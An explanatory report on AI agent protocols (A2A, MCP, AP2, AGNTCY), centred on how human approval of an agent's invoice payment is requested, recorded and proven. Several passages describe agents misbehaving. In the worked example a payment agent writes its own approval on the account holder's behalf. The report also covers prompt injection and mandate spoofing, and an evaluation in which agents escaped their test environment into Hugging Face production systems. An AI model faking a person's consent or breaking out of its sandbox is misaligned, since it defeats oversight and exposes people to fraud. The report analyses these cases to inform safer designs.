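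Unless the agents have agreed otherwise, the A2A specification requires the agent that asked for a credential to receive it outside A2A, for example through a secure web page. That agent may then resume without waiting for a message from its client. The payment can therefore go through before the bookkeeping agent learns that anyone approved it, which is why the specification recommends that clients keep following the task.

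Agents can agree to send credentials back through the chain instead, but then every agent along the way can read them. The specification recommends encrypting sensitive credentials and tying each one to the agent that requested it, so no other agent can use it.

### AUTH_REQUIRED is older than version 1.0

Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from May 2025, includes states called `auth-required` and `rejected`. The Agentic AI Foundation guide lists AUTH_REQUIRED among the changes in version 1.0, which came out in March 2026, but that version only gave the two states longer names.

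The rules for using the state have changed more. In the 2025 version, switching to it was a SHOULD for an agent that needed extra credentials to use another system. The client then fetched the credentials and supplied them in a later message. By version 1.0, switching had become a MUST for an agent that wants its client to obtain authorisation. The specification now also covers human approval, describes how a request can travel up a chain of agents, and by default keeps credentials out of A2A messages. A2A has had a pause for authorisation since its first weeks, but its use for human approval was added later.

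### One invoice, three agents

The 4,800-euro payment could go like this:

1. The manager tells the bookkeeping agent to settle the invoice, and it opens a task with the payment agent.
2. The payment agent opens a separate task with the bank's agent.
3. The bank's agent pauses its task and asks for approval.
4. The payment agent pauses its own task and passes the request to the bookkeeping agent.
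5. The bookkeeping agent shows the request to the manager, who logs in at the bank and approves the payment.
6. The bank's agent makes the payment, and both tasks finish.

In step 3, the bank's agent returns this task:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "bank-task-7",
    "contextId": "bank-context-3",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-5",
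        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "The account holder must approve 4,800 EUR to Example Supplies." }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In step 4, the payment agent writes its own explanation for the bookkeeping agent, and A2A doesn't require it to copy the bank's words. A message such as "Please approve the pending transfer" would satisfy the protocol but leave out the supplier and the amount. The manager would see those details only if the bank's page showed them.

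The payment agent could also skip steps 4 and 5 and answer the bank itself:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-6",
    "taskId": "bank-task-7",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "The account holder approves this payment." }
    ]
  }
}
```

This message is valid A2A. It would look the same if the manager had approved the payment in the company's own application and the agents had relayed the answer.

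If the bank's agent requires the manager's login, the reply has no effect. If the developer lets a model judge whether the reply is good enough, the bank may pay. The payment agent may be entitled to answer, because the company could have signed a contract that lets the provider approve payments up to 10,000 euros. Under A2A, the bank has to find out for itself whether such a contract exists.

### What the payer could later prove

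If the supplier's account turns out to belong to a fraudster, and the company and the bank disagree about who approved the payment, the evidence depends on where the approval took place.

| How the bank got its answer | What the company may have | What the bank may have |
|---|---|---|
| The manager logged in at the bank | A request passed on to the manager | A record of the manager's login and approval |
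| The manager approved in the company's application, and the agents relayed it | A log of the manager's click | A message from the payment agent |
| The payment agent answered by itself | No record of a request | A message from the payment agent |

In the last two cases, the bank has the same evidence whether or not a person approved the payment. The company can show its own logs, but the bank has no reason to accept them as proof, since the company could have altered them.

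A2A's records may not prove that a person approved the action either. A2A lets each agent decide which messages to keep in a task's history, so clients can't count on finding an important message there later. Agents should provide audit trails for sensitive operations but aren't required to. Logins can show the bank that a message came from the payment agent, but the message format has no standard signature from the person who approved the action. Some payment protocols fill this gap with signed mandates.

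The chain is also hard to reconstruct. The bank's task has a different ID from the company's, and the bank MUST show tasks only to callers authorised to see them, which may exclude the company. The Agentic AI Foundation guide notes a similar complaint from developers, that a request can cross from A2A into MCP while each layer keeps separate records. The guide recommends logging task IDs from the start, but all three organisations would have to do so and share their logs.

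### What a permission covers

Even if the manager clearly says yes, A2A doesn't define what the bank's agent may do with the answer. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* reports that the draft of the next specification leaves open a permission's "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics". The manager's approval might cover one invoice or every invoice from this supplier. It might expire that night or still be valid months later. If the manager discovers the fraud an hour later, A2A has no standard way to withdraw the permission before the agent uses it.

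Under the draft, an agent MUST NOT treat the pause itself as permission, and it can't assume that a credential received during one pause covers later messages in the same task. Everything else depends on the agent's developer, the organisation that issues the credential, or an extension to A2A.

One argument for leaving this open is that a bank and a calendar application need different permissions, and a single definition might suit neither. But if each company writes its own definition, then when the bookkeeping agent asks the manager for an approval, it can't tell how far that approval extends.

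### AGNTCY's proposal

AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents. In August 2026 it proposed to fill the gap by combining a verifiable identity for each agent with permissions that apply to a single task.

The identity part is already available. Each agent gets an identifier, which can come from a company's existing login provider, and a signed "Agent Badge" that contains its Agent Card. The bank could check who published the payment agent even if it had never dealt with the publisher, but it would still have to decide whether to trust that company.

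AGNTCY also has a working system of access rules, which it calls task-based access control. Despite the name, the current rules apply to an agent's tools rather than to one task. An administrator can allow a tool, block it or mark it "Needs Approval". If a tool needs approval, the software stops the call and sends a notification to a registered device, where a person has a short time to respond. The software checks the rules at every call, so changes take effect immediately. According to AGNTCY, the notification shows the caller, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. To approve a payment, the manager would also need to know the supplier and the amount.

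Three further pieces don't exist yet, including a bridge that would turn "Needs Approval" into an AUTH_REQUIRED pause so that the request could travel up the chain.

Another proposal is a standard way for the client to declare what it wants done. An MCP call names its tool, but an A2A client can write "Pay invoice 2026-118" and leave the receiving agent to work out the action from the text. A rule that blocks `pay_invoice` then has no tool name to match. Under the proposal, the client would state the skill, action and resource in a separate part of the message. This statement could only narrow what the client was already allowed to do; otherwise, an agent could gain new powers by declaring them.

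The remaining piece is the permission itself. AGNTCY's sample permission is for restarting a computer service. A version for the invoice might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "exp": 1786459927,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-bank-agent-key" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "bank-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "bank-task-7" },
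  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "supplier": "Example Supplies",
    "amount": 4800,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }]
}
```

The permission names the manager, the agents acting for the manager, the task and the allowed payment. The `exp` field sets an expiry time, and `cnf` ties the permission to a key that only the bank's agent holds, so another agent that copied the permission couldn't use it. The supplier, amount and currency are additions to AGNTCY's sample. Without them, the bank's agent could use a valid permission to pay the wrong sum.

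If the bank accepted only permissions like this one, the payment agent could no longer approve the payment by writing its own approval. The company would also have a record that the bank could check. This safeguard would still depend on the issuer asking the right person.

AGNTCY argues for narrow permissions by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had a legitimate goal, and AGNTCY blames permissions that were tied to the agent rather than to its task. Narrow permissions would help only in part, because by AGNTCY's account the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and an agent that exploits such a flaw may bypass permission checks altogether. Tying permissions to the task could still limit what the agent does with any credentials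 it finds.

Others are working on the same gap. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes credentials signed by independent organisations, because agents have no standard way to prove "on whose authority they act". The A2A project started a similar experimental extension in May 2026, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026). A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force would carry the user's identity along the whole delegation chain. If these efforts produce different formats, the bank may be unable to interpret a permission that the payment agent accepts.

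### WeChat and phone assistants

A promise of authorisation can reveal little, as one large consumer deployment shows. In June 2026 Tencent confirmed that it was connecting WeChat, its messaging and payment app, to the AI assistants on several makers' phones. WeChat has 1.4 billion users, and the partners include Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo, according to *Tencent Is Working to Let Phone AI Assistants Trigger WeChat Calls, Messages* (Li, 2026). When a user tells the assistant to send a message or start a call, the assistant passes the instruction to WeChat, which carries it out and returns the result.

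Honor's phones got the feature first, and *荣耀YOYO与微信携手，A2A模式能否改写手机AI合作格局？* (王, 2026) reported that Honor had rolled it out to all its models by 10 June. Tencent named Huawei as a partner, and Caixin Global's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants* (2026) described a gradual rollout at Huawei and the other makers.

Tencent calls the method an "A2A (Agent-to-Agent) collaboration mechanism" and says that "dual authorisation" protects data and privacy. In the statement, which 钛媒体's *微信回应与华为小米等合作* quotes, Tencent doesn't say whether the mechanism is the A2A protocol that the Agentic AI Foundation hosts, or what the two authorisations are.

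One of the two approvals in "dual authorisation" is probably the user's. Honor users told 韦 and 张 (2026), in *发微信不用再点开了？*, that they had to grant authorisation when they first opened the feature. The other could be a separate permission inside WeChat or WeChat's consent to the phone maker, since 王 notes that this approach needs the app maker's authorisation. If it is WeChat's consent, one approval would come from a person and the other from a company.

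The difference matters because the app maker has interests of its own. In late 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a test phone whose assistant read the screen and simulated taps. WeChat, Alipay and several banking apps soon restricted it. With the new method, WeChat receives the instruction itself and decides which actions to offer, which protects users from an assistant that taps the wrong button but also keeps WeChat in control of its app.

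An authorisation given at first use can cover later actions, as an OAuth permission can, and Tencent does not promise in its description that users will be asked before each message. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, warned in 韦 and 张's article that an assistant could carry out a mistaken or malicious instruction without the user seeing it on the screen.

For now, WeChat limits the damage an AI assistant can do by restricting which actions it can take. In a hands-on test on an Honor phone, 爱范儿's *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了* (2026) found that the assistant could send text messages, start calls and open the payment code, but couldn't transfer money or send the cash gifts known as red packets.

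## How do payment protocols record a person's consent?

In the chain of three agents, the bank could receive a message that the account holder had approved a payment and have no way to check whether that was true. Payment protocols address this with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. A seller or a bank can check a payment against the mandate and refuse the payment if the details differ.

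The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed public design of this kind. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Agents can send AP2 mandates inside A2A messages. A few months before the launch, *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) had identified "missing consent flows" and a lack of strong customer authentication as weaknesses of A2A.

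### Roles and mandates in AP2

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order with the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The fifth role is the trusted surface, the screen where the user reads and approves the details.

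The trusted surface must run on ordinary code, without a language model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this is because the protocol's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. However, one company may play several or all of the five roles, so it can run both the agent and the trusted surface that is supposed to check it.

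AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a payment mandate covers the money. Either type can be closed, meaning it applies to one finished order, or open, meaning the agent will complete the order later within set limits.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed checkout | The exact order, as the merchant signed it | The merchant |
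| Closed payment | The payee, the amount, the means of payment and a link to the order | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Open checkout | Limits on merchants and items, and the agent's key | The merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on payees, amounts, dates or total spending, and the agent's key | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

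An open mandate is signed when the user approves it. A closed mandate is signed the same way if the user is present; otherwise, the agent signs it itself.

"The user's signature" can mean two things. In one arrangement, the user has a digital credential from an issuer that the bank trusts, and the wallet signs with the user's key. EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for card payments, published a draft of a common format for such credentials in June. In the other arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user has approved on its screen. This is better evidence than an unsigned message, because the company can't easily deny having sent it, but the bank still has only the company's word that the user agreed.

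### Paying the invoice with the manager present

Suppose that the supplier accepts AP2 and the company pays the 4,800-euro invoice by card:

1. The supplier signs an order that contains the invoice number and the amount.
2. The bookkeeping agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the details to the finance manager, who approves them with a fingerprint. It then signs the mandates.
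4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, which checks that the mandate matches its order.
6. The payment processor checks that the token fits this order. The supplier and the processor then return signed receipts.

The main part of the payment mandate could look like this:

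```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "fingerprint-of-signed-order",
  "payee": { "id": "supplier-17", "name": "Example Supplies" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 480000, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "company-card", "type": "card" }
}
```

The amount is in cents. The `transaction_id` is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the signed order. If anyone changes the order, the hash changes and no longer matches the mandate. If the agent raises the amount to 48,000 euros after the manager approves it, the signature no longer matches the document and the credential provider MUST refuse.

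MCP recommends, but does not require, that a server fingerprint the details of a call that a user has confirmed. AP2 requires a link between the confirmation and those details and has separate parties check it, but an expiry time is optional.

According to the AP2 specification, an ordinary web checkout can often serve the same purpose when the buyer is present. AP2 adds more when the buyer is away.

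### Paying the invoice while the manager is away

Now suppose that the manager tells the agent on Monday to pay the supplier's December invoice when it arrives, provided that it is no more than 5,000 euros. The agent has to repeat back what it understood, and the manager approves two open mandates on the trusted surface. In simplified form, the payment mandate could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
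  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "supplier-17", "name": "Example Supplies" }]
    },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 500000 },
    {
      "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "fingerprint-of-open-checkout"
    }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "public-key-of-bookkeeping-agent" },
  "exp": 1798761599
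}
```

The mandate expires at the end of 2026. As in AGNTCY's sample permission, the `cnf` field ties the mandate to one agent's key, in this case the bookkeeping agent's.

When the invoice for 4,800 euros arrives on Thursday, the agent signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider compares the payee and the amount with the limits. It MUST refuse an invoice for 5,200 euros or one from a different supplier. If a mandate contains a type of limit that the checking software doesn't recognise, the check fails. The merchant or the credential provider can also send the purchase back for the manager to approve in person.

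The agent can still make mistakes within the limits. If the supplier bills 4,950 euros for goods worth 4,800, the payment passes every check. AP2's documentation says only that the limits keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded", and the user has to set them well. The mandate format makes limits optional, so a careless user could sign an open mandate with no maximum amount.

Only the merchant compares the items with the checkout mandate, even though it profits from the sale. The credential provider doesn't normally see the items. If a dishonest merchant skips the comparison, a mismatch may be discovered only when someone compares the two mandates in a dispute.

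Version 0.2 still has gaps and inconsistencies. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but an example in the documentation gives it as 100.50. Two programs that read the unit differently could disagree about a limit by a factor of a hundred. One rule forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but one setting allows monthly reuse. The agent's own software is mainly responsible for avoiding double payments, since credential providers are allowed but not required to reject overlapping mandates.

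If the manager changes plans on Wednesday, cancelling also depends largely on the agent's software, which SHOULD let users manage their active mandates. AP2 doesn't yet cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so a bookkeeping agent that passes the job to a payment provider's agent can't pass on the manager's approval in a standard way.

### What the signature proves

If the company later denies approving the payment, the bank can show a document with the supplier, the amount and a valid signature. The signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed these details and that nobody has changed them since. For a purchase made in the manager's absence, the two layers of mandate also show whether the agent stayed within its limits.

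According to the specification, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". A signature can't prove that, because it covers the data and not the image on the screen. If a faulty trusted surface displayed 480 euros while signing for 4,800, the mandate would still appear valid.

The signature also can't show whether the manager read the details, understood them or had the authority to spend the company's money. The agent drafts the text that the manager approves, so a forged invoice could mislead the agent into naming a fraudster as the payee. If the manager approves without noticing, the mandate to pay the fraudster is still valid.

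In a common invoice fraud, the fraudster keeps the supplier's name but changes the bank account. Even a careful reader would find this hard to spot in AP2, because the payee field has an identifier, a name and an optional web address but no separate place for an account number. The omission would matter for bank transfers, which AP2's designers plan to support more fully, but it matters little for cards, where the money goes to a merchant account that a payment company has set up.

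The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an outside analysis of the protocol's first version, identifies mandate spoofing and agent coercion as weaknesses. Among other measures, it proposes keeping keys in secure hardware, which makes them harder to steal but doesn't prevent a manager from approving the wrong invoice.

### OpenAI, Stripe and the card networks

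OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have their own protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). *Security and Trust*, an online overview of attacks on agent payments, describes consent under ACP as a tap on a confirmation in ChatGPT. Stripe then issues a payment token that works only for that shopping cart. The token limits what the seller can charge, much as a closed mandate does. But OpenAI keeps the evidence of the tap, so a bank has to rely on OpenAI's records. AP2 is similar when the agent's provider signs for the user, except that the merchant and the bank each receive a signed document to keep.

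Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent scheme with Google to work with AP2. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains that the scheme is meant for purchases in which an agent acts on instructions that are hours or days old, when a merchant can no longer assume that the shopper still wants the goods. Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November 2026. It uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Identifying the paying agent helps prevent fraud, but a bank also needs to know what the agent's owner agreed to.

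The card networks are also working on spending limits that cover multiple purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. Each purchase may look fine by itself, but the fourth could exceed the limit even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget limit, but whoever checks it must know about all the earlier payments. In September 2026 EMVCo (2026) proposed "Intent Services", a shared record that merchants, banks and networks could consult and update. This would make budgets easier to enforce, but it would also let more companies see what people have told their agents to buy.

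| Scheme | Who controls it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The FIDO Alliance, since Google donated it in April 2026 | Version 0.2, under further development |
| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe, its creators | Separate from AP2, with consent through ChatGPT |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard contributed it to the FIDO Alliance | Under development alongside AP2 |
| Visa CLI | Visa | New version released in November |
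| Intent Services | EMVCo, which the card networks own | Draft proposal |

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group that is turning AP2 and Verifiable Intent into shared specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The two card networks also decide disputes between banks and merchants, so they have a large part in defining the evidence they judge. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

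Agents buy things for real customers. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live agent transactions in July, and that Meta called shopping the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over 200 dollars. These reports don't show how many purchases came with a signed mandate. AP2's documentation suggests limited use so far. Its sample agents work with mock payment providers, and it describes fully delegated purchases as coming "in the near future".

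The schemes may also remain separate. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies were working in September to make agent payment protocols compatible. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

### Why payments have stronger consent records

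When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank may have to refund the customer, and it can often recover the money from the merchant. A merchant that can't show the customer agreed may lose both the goods and the payment. Merchants and banks therefore have a financial reason to demand proof of consent before a sale, and they can refuse the sale without it.

Developers don't face this pressure to include MCP's confirmation prompt, because someone else usually bears the loss if they leave it out. AP2's designers wanted merchants and banks to accept purchases by agents, and warned that unclear liability could make both hold back. Consumers are cautious too. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

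Not every payment by an agent requires a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2's mandates, uses them only if both sides support them. An agent that has the user's card number could also fill in an ordinary web form, which doesn't require a mandate.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European law already required part of this consent record before agents began to shop. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must normally require strong customer authentication for online payments. The payer has to prove their identity in at least two independent ways, for example with a registered phone and a fingerprint. The bank must also link this check to the specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. If the manager approves 4,800 euros for Example Supplies and someone then changes the amount or the payee, the approval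 becomes invalid.

The directive also generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. If a bank didn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. The bank's record that someone used a card or a login doesn't necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment, and it makes sense to treat a signed mandate with the same caution. Business customers can agree to different terms on proof and liability, so the company in the example may have less protection than a consumer.

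A closed payment mandate fits the European rule well because it contains both details that the law requires. An open mandate fits less easily because, when the manager signs it on Monday, it sets a maximum of 5,000 euros and nobody yet knows the final amount. A bank that wants approval of the exact amount can have the manager approve the finished order on Thursday, but then the agent cannot pay while the manager is away.

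### Deleting data and sending messages

AP2's documentation allows new kinds of mandate for uses other than payment. A company could define one for deleting data, which would name the database, the records and a deadline. The hosting company would then refuse any deletion that didn't match the mandate.

A mandate works only if someone can describe the action precisely beforehand. A payment can be described with a few details, such as an amount and a payee. "Delete the old customer records" is vaguer, because the person and the agent may disagree about which records are old. A mandate could list every record, but few people would read 40,000 entries. For a message, the mandate could fix the recipient and the exact text, but then the agent couldn't adapt the wording without asking again.

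An independent party must also be able to refuse the action. A database host can play this role if every deletion passes through its systems. But if the files are on an employee's laptop, the agent may be able to delete them directly.

The host also needs a reason to insist on a mandate. A bank that pays without authorisation may have to return the money, but a host that carries out a deletion under a valid login may owe its customer nothing. Unless a law or contract makes the host responsible, its main reason to require a mandate is to keep its customers, some of whom may prefer fewer interruptions.

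The harm can also be harder to undo. A bank can often refund a mistaken payment, but nobody can restore records that have no backup or make a recipient forget a confidential message. Getting approval first can therefore matter more for these actions than for a payment, even though the companies that carry them out have less to lose by skipping it.

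## How did MCP and A2A pull ahead of their rivals?

An approval step in a protocol affects only the agents that use that protocol. By late 2026 most large AI companies supported MCP, A2A or both, so a rule in either could apply to many products. But the usual adoption figures overstate how much agents use these protocols, and agents can also act without using either.

### From MCP's release to OpenAI's adoption

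Companies had tried to connect models to other software before MCP. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer on MCP's steering committee, recalls in GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* that every platform had its own function calling, plugins or extensions, but "they just didn't get much traction".

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with example servers that its Claude Desktop application could use from the start. The protocol was already popular inside the company, where every entry at an early hackathon used it. According to GitHub, engineers from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI were helping to extend it within weeks of the release.

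On 26 March 2025 OpenAI's developers announced that their Agents SDK could connect to MCP servers, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. A software development kit (SDK) is a library of ready-made code for building programs. OpenAI also planned to add MCP to ChatGPT's desktop application in the following months. The decision was notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Google had announced support by April. In December 2025 the Model Context Protocol blog listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code among the applications that worked with MCP.

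### How A2A absorbed IBM's protocol

The contest between agent-to-agent protocols was short. IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025 to run BeeAI, its open-source agent platform, and donated both to the Linux Foundation later that month. (OpenAI and Stripe's shopping protocol, also abbreviated ACP, is unrelated.) Google launched A2A in April, and it became a Linux Foundation project on 23 June (Linux Foundation, 2025).

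Kate Blair, who led ACP's development at IBM, and Todd Segal, who co-led A2A's at Google, recount in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (2025) that their teams soon noticed how similar their approaches were. ACP's code repository, i-am-bee's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, became read-only on 27 August, and the companies announced the protocols' merger two days later. IBM moved BeeAI to A2A and published a migration guide for ACP's users. Blair joined A2A's steering committee, which already had members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP.

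A2A's corporate backing is a more likely reason for its win than timing or neutral hosting, because IBM's protocol, ACP, came out first and had a neutral host about three months before A2A did. Many of the companies behind A2A sell the software that businesses would want their agents to work with. ACP was also fairly easy to give up, because it was only five months old and few products can have depended on it.

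### Where the Agent Network Protocol and AGNTCY stand

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has the more ambitious aim of letting agents find and verify each other across the open internet without a central company. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a digital identity that its owner controls. In May 2025, Ehtesham and colleagues suggested that companies adopt four protocols in stages, starting with MCP, then ACP, then A2A, and finally ANP for open marketplaces of agents. Three months later, ACP had merged into A2A.

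ANP has not gained similar standing with the large platforms. When the Agentic AI Foundation described its agent standards in August 2026, it assigned communication between agents to A2A and didn't include ANP. Developers may still use ANP elsewhere. Its main advantage is trust between agents whose owners have never dealt with each other, which matters less to a company that connects its agents to known suppliers and banks.

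AGNTCY began at Cisco as a broader foundation for agents to discover and communicate with each other, but it now mostly builds on A2A. In the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls A2A "the syntactic layer" for agent communication and sees room to add richer meaning on top of it. AGNTCY's access-control proposal also extends A2A.

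### Do MCP and A2A compete?

The foundation that hosts both protocols presents them as layers, in which MCP connects agents to tools and data and A2A connects them to other agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

The layers overlap because an agent can be offered as a tool. The payment provider could put its agent behind an MCP server with one tool, `settle_invoice`. The bookkeeping agent would call this tool like any other and might have no indication that a second model was doing the work. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) treats MCP as a general channel through which agents can coordinate. A speaker quoted by the Agentic AI Foundation argued that MCP already behaves like an agent-to-agent protocol.

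The choice between MCP and A2A affects when a person can intervene. The company's host can hold an MCP call to `settle_invoice` before sending it, but under A2A the approval request may come only later, from the payment agent.

MCP and A2A compete for some of the same work. A provider with a single, well-defined service can reach ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through MCP without supporting A2A. A2A is more useful when the work is open-ended, takes days or passes through several organisations.

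### What the adoption figures count

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97 million | December 2025 | Monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs |
| 10,000 | December 2025 | MCP servers that the maintainers call active |
| Over 400 million | July 2026 | Monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs |
| Over 950 | July 2026 | MCP servers in the directory for Claude |
| Over 150 | April 2026 | Organisations that support A2A |

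The December figures come from the Model Context Protocol blog and the July ones from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use because software teams often have automated systems that reinstall every library each time they test a program. One team can generate hundreds of downloads in a week without any agent calling a tool. Many people may also use a server that its operator installed only once, so there may be more or fewer users than downloads.

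In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 MCP tools, Stein (2026) uses downloads to estimate trends but cautions that they don't show whether anyone calls the tools. Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If coding agents now write and test much of this software, some of the growth in downloads may come from their automated work.

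The A2A figure is the number of organisations that support the protocol. A supporting organisation might run thousands of A2A tasks a day or might only have endorsed the protocol. The number rose from just over 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, but the Linux Foundation gave no count of agents, tasks or messages in its announcement.

Microsoft has built A2A into Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio, and AWS supports it in Bedrock AgentCore, so their customers can use the protocol without building the connection themselves. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. These integrations are better evidence of adoption than a list of supporters, although a feature in a cloud service may have few users.

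### Live servers and traffic

Internet scans have found thousands of live MCP servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers from 28,715 possible addresses. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the security company Censys, reports 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that increase probably came from better coverage, because Censys had only begun collecting the data on 24 April. About 43% of the 12,520 services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other, and only nine processed payments.

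Many servers don't last. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 464 servers in one scan in July and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared about three days later. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tried 179 servers listed in two public registries and could reach only 76. These results suggest that a large share of servers are experiments or abandoned projects. But scans miss every server that runs on a user's own computer or inside a company's network, so they can understate use.

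There is much less evidence about A2A. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI Research found 285 A2A systems and 1,467 MCP servers exposed on the open internet. The ratio of about one to five fits the impression that MCP is far ahead, but the scan may miss systems such as a bank's agent that serves only known business partners.

Tool calls are the most direct measure of use, since each one is an attempt by an agent to do something. ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls more than doubled in August 2026, reaching 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Resend, an email service, passed a million MCP calls in a month. The foundation gives no total for ChatGPT, and the January level may have been low because OpenAI was still expanding its support for tools that take actions. The growth is evidence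 that agents use MCP, but it doesn't show what share of all agent activity goes through it.

### Why MCP spread so quickly

MCP pulled ahead partly because it arrived after models had learned to call functions and before another company offered a widely accepted common format. But being early was not enough on its own, since the earlier plugin systems had a head start and still failed to spread beyond their own platforms.

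MCP was also easy to adopt. Padilla attributes the pace of its adoption to how easily an existing service, such as a database, can be exposed as an MCP server. A company that already had software for paying invoices could add a thin layer that described the software to a model and passed the model's calls to it.

Developers still needed a reason to write that layer. A server is useless without an application that connects to it, and few people want an application that has nothing to connect to. Anthropic avoided this problem by releasing Claude Desktop support and example servers together, so developers could try their own servers on the first day in a product people already used.

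OpenAI's adoption then made each server more useful, because a tool built for Claude could also work with OpenAI's agents. This reuse across vendors is the clearest difference between MCP and earlier plugin systems. But OpenAI's adoption was also partly a result of MCP's early success, since developers had already written servers for the protocol. MCP's open design mattered too, because rivals that adopted it could help change the protocol rather than leave every decision to Anthropic.

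Most of this account comes from people who helped build MCP, and they have reason to credit openness and cooperation. No one can test how much difference OpenAI's 2025 announcement made. But the order of events suggests that a usable product and example servers started the growth, and that rivals' support turned a popular project into a standard.

### Did missing security rules help?

MCP's first specification did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. The March 2025 revision adopted OAuth as the standard method but left authorisation optional. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the live servers in their scan still exposed their tools without authentication.

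This probably made experiments easier, because a developer could put a small server online in an afternoon without setting up logins. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations. One of the open servers was a customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could read over 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

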